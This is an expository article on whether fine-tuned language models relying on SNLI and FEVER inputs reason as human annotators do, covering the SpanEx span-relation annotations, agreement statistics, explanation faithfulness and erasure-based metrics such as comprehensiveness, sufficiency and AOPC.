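# Comparing how fine-tuned language models and human annotators reason over two texts

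## What it means to ask whether a model decides as people do

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one short text, the premise, entails a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the pair is labelled neutral. Fact verification is a similar task of deciding whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to tell. A language model trained on labelled examples of either task can give the right label without anyone knowing what in the two texts produced it. Researchers therefore compare such models with people, asking whether the words that people cite as their reasons also drive the model's answer, and whether the model connects those words across the two texts as people do.

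*Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2023) makes this comparison using SpanEx, a dataset in which annotators marked which phrase in one text bears on which phrase in the other. In one example, the premise is "Two women are running", the hypothesis is "Two men are walking", and the label is contradiction. Most people asked to explain the label would point to two contrasts, women against men and running against walking. The words "two" and "are" appear in both sentences and don't explain the contradiction.

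### The two datasets

Even so small a contradiction depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same event. Without it, both could be true, since two women could be running in one street while two men walk in another. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, faced this difficulty when they built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). In their example, one sentence says that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe one event and neutral if they may describe two. If annotators never assume a shared event, only sweeping universal statements can contradict each other. If they always assume one, a sentence about a judge's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about someone eating a sandwich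 for lunch. Bowman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by tying both sentences of a pair to a single scene.

The scenes came from Flickr30k, a collection of photo captions. A crowd worker read a caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise, each new sentence became a hypothesis, and the kind of sentence requested became the label. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way.

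For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label, and a label needed three of the five votes to become the gold label (the one that counts as correct). About 2% of those pairs had no majority and only 58% were unanimous, so "the human label" is often just the majority's choice. Workers agreed least about neutral pairs.

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, built the standard fact verification dataset differently, by having claims written and judged in separate steps. Annotators took sentences from the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote claims that each held a single fact. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, swapping in a similar or dissimilar entity or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In the second step, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence labelled each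 of the 185,445 claims as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the verdict. NotEnoughInfo claims came with no evidence, so anyone who wants to pair them with a second text has to find one. Ray Choudhury and colleagues used an existing retrieval system to collect sentences close to the claim.

To treat the two tasks together, Ray Choudhury and colleagues match entailment with "supports", contradiction with "refutes" and neutral with "not enough information". They treat the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. This works well enough, though the two tasks have different standards of judgement. SNLI's workers could use what they knew about the world, whereas Thorne and colleagues wanted annotators to leave their own knowledge out. For example, they advised the label NotEnoughInfo for the claim "Shakira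 is Canadian" next to a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. An SNLI worker might well have offered the same pair as a contradiction.

In both datasets, the label should depend on both texts. An SNLI premise cannot settle the label alone, at least by design, because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for it. A hypothesis shouldn't settle it alone either. "Two men are walking" follows from "Two men are walking slowly through a park", is neutral with respect to "Two men are outdoors", and contradicts the sentence about the running women. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, treat dependence on both texts as a necessary, or at least desirable, condition of interesting inference, and call a solution that ignores the premise degenerate. For fact verification, Schuster,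 Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win a Wimbledon title. The claim was true until she won in 2019, so the correct label for the same wording depends on the evidence.

### Inside a fine-tuned encoder

The models in this comparison are mostly encoders, networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers) and do not write text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known one, BERT. They first trained it on unlabelled books and Wikipedia articles to predict words hidden from the input and whether one passage followed another. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task, such as the pairs in SNLI.

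BERT takes both texts as one sequence: a special classification marker, the premise, a separator and the hypothesis. Each token (a word or a piece of one) starts as the sum of three vectors, which encode the token itself, the text it belongs to and its position. The "two" in the premise and the "two" in the hypothesis therefore start as different vectors.

Attention then mixes the tokens. In the scheme of Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the network computes three further vectors for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$, and the output for token $i$ is a weighted sum of all the values:

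$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing too large. The output for "men" can therefore draw on "women", "running" and every other token, including "men" itself. Earlier systems often encoded the two texts separately and then related them. Devlin and colleagues point out that when both texts are in one sequence, attention encodes and relates them at the same time, in both directions.

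A network has a stack of layers, each of which runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel. The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 tables of attention weights for a single pair of sentences. None of these tables has a label indicating that "women" and "men" are opposites.

After the last layer, the vector at the classification marker, $c$, summarizes the whole pair. In the smaller BERT, it has 768 entries. A linear layer with weight matrix $W$ turns it into three label probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wc)$. This adds 2,304 weights, which fine-tuning adjusts along with all of the model's existing parameters, about 110 million. *RoBERTa* (2019) starts from the same design and re-examines its pretraining choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of small, fast models, still treats classification from this one vector as a basic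 pattern, but cautions that it discards useful information in other tokens and earlier layers.

The training signal contains very little information, and this matters most for the comparison with people. For the running pair, the penalty during fine-tuning is $-\log p(\text{contradiction})$, which shrinks as the probability of the correct label rises, regardless of which words caused the rise.

### Label, reliance and connection

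Suppose a model answers "contradiction" for the running pair. We can easily check that this matches the human label. But Sun (2026) observes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a correct answer alone does not show whether the model relied on the intended parts of the input or reasoned in line with human expectations. A model can do one without the other.

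A model that has learned only that hypotheses containing "walking" tend to be contradictions would give the human label without using "women", "men" or "running". Another model might count the words in each text that are missing from the other, and answer "contradiction" when the count is high. This model would rely on exactly the words people would cite, since "women", "running", "men" and "walking" are all unmatched and removing any of them lowers the count. But it never compares "women" with "men". It would also find four unmatched words in "Two girls are jogging" and "Two children are exercising" and answer "contradiction", where people see an entailment. A model connects the words as people do only if its answer depends on the contrasts between "women" and "men" and between "running" and "walking".

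The question has three parts: whether the model gives the human label, whether it relies on the words people cite, and whether it connects those words as people do. SpanEx's annotators could see the correct label, so their marks record how people justify a label, which may differ from how they would first decide on it.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Answering the last two questions requires an explanation of what the model used to reach its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people.

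An explanation's plausibility can be judged from the texts and the explanation, but its faithfulness also depends on the model. If the answer of the model that reacts to "walking" alone were explained with the sentence "the premise is about women and the hypothesis is about men", readers would accept the explanation at once, but it would be false of this model. An explanation that highlights only "walking" would be faithful, but readers would rightly object that walking contradicts nothing unless the other text says someone is running. For a model that does contrast women with men, the same sentence about women and men would be faithful, and just as plausible as before.

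An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, generates a justification after the model has made its prediction. Nothing guarantees that the justification is related to the prediction. They also consider a judge who reads a model's prediction about reoffending along with its explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome.

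Usefulness is also a poor guide to how a model reasons. In another of their cases, a fictional system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with its help, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Overlap between a model's explanation and human annotations is evidence of plausibility. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from the model's own behaviour, such as whether its prediction changes when someone erases the supposedly important words. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation leaves something out.

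### Why a list of words is not enough

A common form of explanation gives each input word a score, called an attribution, for its contribution to the prediction. In the running example, the scores might be 0.3 each for "women" and "men" and 0.2 each for "running" and "walking". These scores fit a model that contrasts women with men and the word counter equally well, and they don't rule out a model that has tied "women" to "walking". Jacovi and Goldberg trace such explanations to an assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently.

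The assumption suits these tasks badly, as a simple example shows. Suppose the premise and hypothesis share a verb, only their nouns vary, and a model's score for contradiction is a sum $f(a) + g(b)$, where $a$ is the noun in the premise and $b$ the noun in the hypothesis. Women–men and men–women should score high, and women–women and men–men should score low. But the two high cases add up to $f(\text{women}) + g(\text{men}) + f(\text{men}) + g(\text{women})$, and so do the two low ones. Because the label depends on the combination of nouns, no choice of word scores can put both contradictions above a threshold and both entailments below it. Real attribution methods avoid this problem by scoring each pair of texts afresh, but their lists of word scores still leave out the combination.

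*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) distinguishes explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens, and pairs of spans, where a span is a run of adjacent words. Its example is a FEVER claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Single tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". A token pair might join "USA" to "California", which shows a link between the two words but hardly any reasoning. The span pair joins "the most populous county in the USA" to "Los Angeles County", which lets a reader see the step that supports the claim.

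### When a reason stops holding

A model that chooses the right label for a reason people wouldn't use stays right only as long as that reason correlates with the label. The model that reacts to "walking" would do well on any test where "walking" often appears in the contradictions, but it would fail on the premise "Two men are strolling" and the hypothesis "Two men are walking", which the premise entails. This is a practical worry for SNLI, because Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that its writing procedure leaves clues to the label in the hypotheses. Test pairs written in the same way carry the same clues, so accuracy on them may not expose the problem. Similarly, a fact-verification system that bases its verdict on the claim alone must give the same answer about Halep before and after her Wimbledon win, so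 it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

However, departing from people's reasons is not always a fault. SNLI treats the two sentences as describing the same scene, so either contrast in the running pair is enough for a contradiction. A model that compared only women with men would use half of what people cite, but its answer would still be sound if the men in the hypothesis were running too.

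## How annotators' reasons are recorded

People who label the running pair a contradiction do not usually say why, so researchers have to ask for their reasons separately and choose a format for them. That choice limits the comparison, because researchers can compare a model's reasons only with what annotators were able to record. SpanEx's annotators linked phrases across the two texts and named the relation between them. Annotators for other datasets highlighted words, wrote explanations or picked out evidence sentences.

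### The SpanEx procedure

SpanEx contains 7,071 instances: 3,865 premise–hypothesis pairs from SNLI and 3,206 evidence–claim pairs from FEVER, with roughly equal numbers for each label. Ray Choudhury and colleagues sampled at random from the test portions of both datasets and took 1,100 training instances from each dataset so that later work could train models on the annotations. They discarded the 16.8% of FEVER instances that had more than one evidence sentence, because explaining those would require links within the evidence. The claim about the Rodney King riots would be excluded, for example, because it needs one sentence about the riots and another about the county.

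Three professional annotators worked on every instance. All were university-educated and fluent in English, and one was a native speaker. They practised on 200 instances from each dataset, with two rounds of feedback, before starting the main batch. For each instance they saw both texts, the correct label and a diagram of how the words group into phrases, which they were free to ignore.

The annotators began with high-level spans, each the longest run of words, short of the whole text, that has a meaning of its own and stands in one of SpanEx's relations to a span in the other text. They then looked inside each high-level pair for low-level spans, the shortest spans that still hold a relation. Low-level spans are mostly single words, averaging 1.06 to 1.42 tokens depending on the dataset and relation, while high-level spans average 2.49 to 6.48 tokens. Some high-level pairs contain no low-level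 pair because their smaller pieces do not form a coherent relation.

Annotators could choose among three relations:

- **Synonym**: both spans denote the same thing, as with "two young children" and "two kids".
- **Antonym**: the spans denote opposites, as with "one tan girl" and "a boy". This is looser than the dictionary sense. The guidelines give "parent and child" as an example, though one person can be both.
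- **Hypernym**: one span is more general than the other, as "a couple" is more general than "two married people". Annotators also recorded which text contained the general span, so this relation comes in two directions.

When each span has a detail that the other lacks, as with "a tall woman" and "a woman in a hat", annotators following the guidelines mark a hypernym in both directions.

Software completed the record by adding a synonym wherever the same word appeared in both texts, except for very common words such as "the", and by listing every span without a partner as a dangler. Because the software inferred danglers from missing links, it recorded a span as having no counterpart even if an annotator had simply overlooked the link. At the low level in FEVER, the software added 37,109 matches, while people marked only 5,822 pairs.

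It is not entirely clear who recorded identical phrases. Ray Choudhury and colleagues write that annotators skipped them at both levels, but the guidelines in their appendix told annotators to mark them at the high level. The counts fit the guidelines better. Annotators marked 19,785 high-level synonyms in FEVER and only 1,033 low-level ones, which makes sense if they were linking names that the claim repeats from the evidence.

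For the running pair, a complete record looks like this:

| Level | Premise | Hypothesis | Relation | Added by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Two women | Two men | antonym | annotator |
| High | are running | are walking | antonym | annotator |
| Low | women | men | antonym | annotator |
| Low | running | walking | antonym | annotator |
| Low | Two | Two | synonym | software |

The software would ignore the repeated "are" because it is a very common word, and would also ignore "Two" if its list of common words includes numbers. The two high-level pairs cover both sentences, so there are no high-level danglers.

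Other hypotheses would involve the other relations. "Two people are moving" follows from the premise, and both of its high-level spans are hypernyms of their partners. "Two women are running for a bus" is neutral. The premise has the more general span, "are running", and "for a bus" is a dangler because it has no partner at the low level.

### From relations to labels

The label determined which relations the annotators could use. A contradiction needed at least one antonym, and only contradictions could contain antonyms. In an entailment, every word of the hypothesis had to belong to a synonym pair or to a hypernym pair whose general span was in the hypothesis. A neutral instance needed either a hypernym pair whose general span was in the premise or a dangler in the hypothesis. Ray Choudhury and colleagues sent back instances that broke these rules.

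The annotation rules allowed antonyms only in contradictions, so all 8,348 antonyms that annotators marked in SNLI occur there. The neat match between relations and labels in the finished dataset therefore results from the rules and isn't a finding about how people reason.

The rules come from natural logic, an approach that judges inferences from the wording of sentences without translating them into formal logic. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning (2009) treat an expression as the set of things it describes. Two sets divide the world into four regions: things in both, things only in the first, things only in the second, and things in neither. Each region is either empty or occupied, which gives sixteen combinations. MacCartney and Manning set aside nine that involve an expression that describes nothing, such as "round square cupola", or everything. The other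 seven are their basic relations. For each relation, the table shows the label it produces when it holds between a whole premise and a whole hypothesis, and its nearest equivalent in SpanEx.

| Relation | Example | The two sets | Label | SpanEx equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | couch, sofa | are identical | entailment | synonym |
| Forward entailment | crow, bird | first lies inside second | entailment | hypernym in the hypothesis |
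| Reverse entailment | European, French | second lies inside first | neutral | hypernym in the premise |
| Negation | human, nonhuman | never overlap and together include everything | contradiction | antonym |
| Alternation | cat, dog | never overlap but leave some things out | contradiction | antonym |
| Cover | animal, nonhuman | overlap and together include everything | neutral | none |
| Independence | hungry, hippo | fit none of the above | neutral | dangler |

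MacCartney and Manning's natural logic method edits the premise into the hypothesis one change at a time, finds the relation each edit produces, adjusts it for the surrounding words and combines the results. Suppose the premise is "Stimpy is a cat" and the hypothesis is "Stimpy is not a poodle". Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives an alternation. Inserting "not" gives a negation, and the two combine into a forward entailment because no cat is a dog. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" gives another forward entailment, because a more specific word after "not" makes the sentence true in more cases. The premise therefore entails the hypothesis.

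SpanEx has no equivalent of the adjusting and combining steps. Annotators who saw the Stimpy pair with its entailment label could not mark "cat" and "poodle" as antonyms, even though the entailment holds only because nothing is both a cat and a poodle. At best, they could record "not a poodle" as a hypernym of "a cat".

Contradictions also depend on the surrounding words. "Everyone was early" excludes "everyone was late", but "someone was early" is compatible with "someone was late". "Two women are running" behaves like the "someone" sentence, so the running pair is a contradiction only under SNLI's assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) points out that earlier inference datasets did not assume a shared event and would treat such pairs as neutral. In this calculus, the method can draw hardly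 any conclusion from two contrasts (alternations) in a row, so they make no stronger a case than one. For example, "cat" and "dog" exclude each other, but changing "cat" to "dog" and back again leaves the sentence as it was.

In FEVER, whether two words count as antonyms can depend on the label. In the earlier example of Shakira's nationality, a SpanEx annotator who saw the label NotEnoughInfo could not mark "Canadian" and "Colombian" as antonyms and would probably leave "Canadian" as a dangler. If the label were Refuted, the annotator would have to find a pair of antonyms, and the two nationalities would be the obvious choice.

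Natural logic handles only some inferences. MacCartney and Manning's program correctly answered 70% of problems in a three-label test suite organised by linguistic phenomenon, but only 59% in a more natural two-label collection, where many problems required paraphrase or reasoning about time.

Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, argues that relations between spans are necessary for an explanation but far from sufficient. In his example, the premise mentions drugs that "slow down or halt" Alzheimer's disease, and the hypothesis says that the disease is treated using drugs. An annotator could record that slowing a disease down and halting it are both ways of treating it, but a full explanation also has to account for the word "or". His proposed proof assumes that the hypothesis is false, considers a drug that slows the disease and then a drug that halts it, and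 reaches an inconsistency in both cases. He adds that a model might have learned both relations without having used them in a sound inference. He grants that span relations are easy to score automatically, which is a large part of their appeal for comparing people with models.

### How far three annotators agree

Ray Choudhury and colleagues measure agreement on relations with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects the observed agreement for the amount expected by chance. Suppose $n$ annotators each assign every one of $N$ items to a category, and $n_{ij}$ of them put item $i$ in category $j$. The proportion of annotator pairs that agree on item $i$ is

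$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

If two annotators call a span pair an antonym and the third calls it a hypernym, one of the three possible pairs of annotators agrees, so $P_i = 1/3$. Let $\bar{P}$ be the average of $P_i$ over all items, and $p_j$ the share of all judgements that fall in category $j$. Then

$$P_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree on everything and 0 when their agreement is no better than chance. Bowman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for the original labels in SNLI, ranging from 0.60 for neutral to 0.77 for contradiction, and Thorne and colleagues report 0.68 for those in FEVER. Most of SpanEx's figures for relations are higher, after converting them from a scale of 100.

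Agreement on which spans to link is much lower. Under exact matching, two annotators' pairs count as the same only if they contain the same words on both sides, while relaxed matching requires just one shared word on each side. The percentages below are shares of all distinct pairs that annotators marked.

| | Exact: one annotator | Exact: all three | Exact: kappa | Relaxed: one annotator | Relaxed: all three | Relaxed: kappa |
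|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, low | 54% | 11% | 86.45 | 45% | 20% | 68.96 |
| SNLI, high | 52% | 24% | 84.56 | 11% | 65% | 72.22 |
| FEVER, low | 61% | 15% | 91.89 | 44% | 33% | 87.52 |
| FEVER, high | 47% | 33% | 70.93 | 17% | 68% | 74.65 |

Under exact matching, roughly half of the span pairs were marked by only one annotator. At the high level, most of this disagreement is about where a span begins and ends. For example, one annotator might mark "Two women" where another marks "women". Relaxed matching counts these as the same, which reduces the share of SNLI span pairs marked by only one annotator from 52% to 11%.

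At the low level, it drops only from 54% to 45%. Most low-level spans are single words, so annotators have little room to disagree about where a span starts or ends, and they must often have linked different words. In the example pair, the rules require only one antonym, so one annotator could link "women" with "men" and another "running" with "walking", and both would be right. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that annotators' reasons are complementary and together explain a label more fully than any one annotator's do. This is plausible, but the record would look the same if annotators had simply stopped after the first antonym.

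Kappa can be high despite all this because it measures only agreement on the choice of relation, and only for pairs that all three annotators marked. For low-level spans in SNLI, all three marked 831 of 7,437 pairs. If they have all linked "women" with "men" in what they know to be a contradiction, they have little room to disagree about the relation. For an entailment, the rules allow only two relations. Kappa's chance correction pools the relations across entailment, neutral and contradiction, so it does not remove the agreement that comes from annotators seeing the same label.

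The annotators also agreed more often than the lowest kappa, 70.93 for high-level spans in FEVER, suggests. About 93% of the pairs that all three annotators marked there are synonyms, so two annotators choosing at random in those proportions would agree about 87% of the time. Low-level spans in FEVER, which have the highest kappa, have more varied relations, and chance agreement is only about 52%. These rough figures imply that the annotators actually agreed about 96% of the time in both cases.

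The low agreement on spans matters more for comparisons with models, because a model that relies on a link one annotator left out may be using a link another annotator marked. The models that Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested depended more on the pairs with higher agreement.

### Highlighted words, written reasons and evidence sentences

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected reasons for every pair in SNLI. Their 6,325 crowd workers wrote one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. Each worker saw the premise, hypothesis and label, highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, and then wrote an explanation. The explanation had to include at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way. It also had to contain other words, because Camburu and colleagues wanted it to state how the highlighted words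 were connected.

The highlighting rules differed by label:

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | at least one word | optional |
| Contradiction | at least one word | at least one word |
| Neutral | not allowed | at least one word |

Camburu and colleagues explain that the rule for neutral pairs was meant to emphasise that the relation is asymmetric and to stop workers from confusing the two sentences. For entailment pairs, workers did not have to highlight words in the hypothesis, although *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later account of the same dataset, notes that the instructions encouraged them to do so.

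These rules make the highlights a poor record of how people connect two texts. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a child laughing in a swing with a woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The worker explained that "child" does not imply "daughter" and "woman" does not imply "mother", but could highlight only the two words in the hypothesis. A model that relied on "child" would seem to disagree with the human highlights, even though the worker mentioned that word in the explanation. SpanEx would record the link, with "child" as a hypernym of "daughter".

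For contradictions, annotators highlight words in both sentences, but the highlights, like lists of word scores, don't show which words belong together. A missing highlight is also hard to interpret, because Camburu and colleagues asked annotators to concentrate on words the two sentences did not share and, for neutral and contradictory pairs, accepted an explanation that gave only one of several reasons.

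Written explanations state the connection, but they are harder to compare. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. One person's explanation scored 22.51 against two others for the same pair, and a model's explanations scored almost the same (22.40). Yet when they read a sample of the model's explanations for pairs it had labelled correctly, only about 35% of the explanations were correct.

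Camburu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 human explanations and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the justification. They also replaced the 11% of explanations that followed uninformative templates, such as stating that the whole premise implies the whole hypothesis.

FEVER's annotators recorded whole sentences as evidence. Under their guidelines, they judged whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe that the claim was true, or stronger reason to believe that it was false. These records are useful for finding evidence in Wikipedia but of little help in judging how a model reads it. SpanEx keeps only claims with a single evidence sentence, so for a supported or refuted claim the FEVER rationale is the entire first text.

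Those rationales are also incomplete. Thorne and colleagues gave expert annotators unlimited time to find every evidence sentence for 1% of the data. Compared with this fuller set, 95.42% of the sentences ordinary annotators chose were correct, but they found only 72.36% of the evidence. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them listing his films. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), which describes a competition on the dataset, reports that annotators later judged new evidence that competing systems found, and that the organisers used it to extend the test set. A model can therefore use good evidence that the original annotators missed.

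People can also choose the right label while giving an inadequate reason. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples, they found only four with the wrong label. In most of the faulty annotations, the label was correct but the selected evidence was not enough to establish it.

### Reasons for a label someone else chose

The annotators for SpanEx and e-SNLI justified a label they could already see, although Ray Choudhury and colleagues describe SpanEx as capturing the human decision-making process. FEVER is the only one of the three datasets whose annotators gave their reasons while choosing the label.

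The difference matters most when people would have chosen different labels. In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Of five people, three chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Under SpanEx's rules, its three annotators would all see the label "neutral" and would probably record that "costumed" is more general than "in a fairy costume". An annotator who thought the pair was a contradiction could not record that, and readers of the finished record could not tell that the label had been in doubt.

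The label may also affect how people phrase their reasons. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to predict the label from the explanation alone, without the premise or hypothesis, and it was right 96.83% of the time. Workers nearly always wrote explanations that indicated the label, although an explanation such as "A woman is a person" could support either an entailment or a contradiction, depending on the two sentences. One would expect this from people arguing for a known answer, but people who had reached the answer themselves might write in much the same way.

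People who accept the same label can still have different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts written explanations into eight categories. Six depend on the texts:

- coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing)
- sentence structure
- word meaning
- implied meaning
- information missing from the premise
- logical conflict

The other two categories depend on knowledge of the world, one on everyday facts and the other on social norms and typical causes. A trained annotator applied the categories to the three explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI pairs. For 61.2% of the pairs, the explanations fell into more than one category. The figure was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. A few long explanations contained several reasons and were split up, so not all of this variety comes from differences between people.

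Highlights can hide differences in annotators' reasons. In one example from *LiTEx*, two workers highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other said that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. SpanEx would probably record a single antonym pair for both. Almost a third of the explanations in *LiTEx* fall into its largest category, which covers norms and typical causes. SpanEx's relations can reflect these only indirectly. Agreement on a SpanEx relation is therefore weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it may appear.

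*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same categories to two datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, whose annotators chose labels and explained their own choices. It compared four annotators in each dataset. In VariErr, all four chose the same label for 44% of the items, and on those items two annotators gave the same kind of reason 76% of the time. In LiveNLI, all four agreed on the label for only 22% of the items, and two annotators gave the same kind of reason on those items 62% of the time. They still did so 54% of the time on the LiveNLI items where the annotators had used all three labels, so agreement on the label is a rather weak predictor of agreement on the reason.

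Annotators can also point to the same missing information but choose different labels. In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about agency management and considered what evidence would support or contradict them. The hypothesis states that the hunches weren't realistic. One annotator chose neutral because the text did not say whether the hunches were realistic. Another chose contradiction because the text did not say that they were unrealistic. Two others also chose contradiction, but one argued that an author probably knows the subject well enough to have realistic hunches, and the other argued that the author had given evidence for them.

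In both datasets, Hong and colleagues found that annotators who gave the same kind of reason agreed on the label more often than annotators who chose the same label agreed on the kind of reason. They also found that individual annotators had strong habits in the kinds of reasons they gave. One LiveNLI annotator appealed to norms and typical causes in 54% of explanations, while another did so in only 16%. SpanEx has three annotators, so some of what it records as human reasoning may be their personal habits.

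## How removing and keeping text measures what a model relies on

SpanEx's annotations mark specific words, so researchers can delete those words and see how this affects a model's answer. If a model answers "contradiction" for the example pair because of the contrasts people mark, its confidence should fall when "women", "men", "running" and "walking" are deleted, and stay high when only those four words are kept.

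### The four scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark that brings together datasets with human rationales, gave the two tests their usual form. Let $x$ be the whole input, $r$ the words offered as an explanation, and $\hat{y}$ the label that the model predicts for $x$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

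where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the explaining words. If the model needed those words, its confidence falls a long way without them, so comprehensiveness should be high. If they were enough, its confidence barely falls when they stand alone, so sufficiency should be low. Both scores follow the label the model originally chose, even when that label is wrong.

Many explanations rank the words, and the result then depends on how many of the top words one removes. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages over that choice. It comes from image recognition. The procedure in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) is to destroy an image region by region. With a good ranking, the evidence for the predicted class should vanish quickly when the most relevant regions go first and survive for a long time when they go last. For text, the score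 is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x^{(k)})\right]$$

If $x^{(k)}$ is the input without its top $k$ words, this is AOPC-Comp. If $x^{(k)}$ contains only the top $k$ words, it is AOPC-Suff.

All figures for the example pair in this section are invented. Suppose a model predicts a contradiction with confidence 0.92, and a method ranks the words "men", "women", "walking", "running". Removing them one by one in that order lowers the confidence to 0.74, 0.62, 0.45 and 0.35. The drops are 0.18, 0.30, 0.47 and 0.57, and they average 0.304 when we include the zero for $k=0$, where no words are removed. Researchers stop at different points. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021), whose protocol SpanEx follows, goes up to ten words, while *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of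 Attribution Methods* (2022) uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

Post-hoc accuracy looks only at the label. It is the share of the $N$ instances in which the model still gives the right answer $y_i$ when it sees only the top $k$ words:

$$\text{PHA}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_y\, p(y\mid x_i^{(k)}) = y_i\right]$$

A drop in confidence from 0.92 to 0.51 costs nothing here, because "contradiction" is still the likeliest label.

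Papers differ on whether a high or low sufficiency score is good. In SpanEx and *ERASER*, low is good. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed the score to $1 - \max(0,\, p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid r))$, so that high is good and a gain in confidence counts the same as no change. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, build on that version, as does *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024). The 2024 paper also divides by the score of a random explanation, so anything above 1 is better than chance. Sun and colleagues give an explanation 1 if the predicted label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so high is good there too. If the model's confidence is 0.80 when it sees only the four contrasting words, sufficiency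 is 0.12 by the *ERASER* definition, 0.88 by Carton's and 1 by Sun's.

### Explanations without a ranking

SpanEx's annotators did not rank their span pairs by importance, so one cannot select the top $k$. Ray Choudhury and colleagues instead remove or keep all the annotated pairs of a relation at once. This changes a lot of text, and scores tend to move more when more words change, so they divide each score by the number of words changed to compare explanations of different lengths. They still call the score AOPC, although a single step leaves no curve to average over.

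For the running pair, the division has a large effect:

| Spans removed | Words | Confidence left | Fall | Fall per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level: women, men, running, walking | 4 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.1425 |
| High-level: Two women, Two men, are running, are walking | 8 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.074 |

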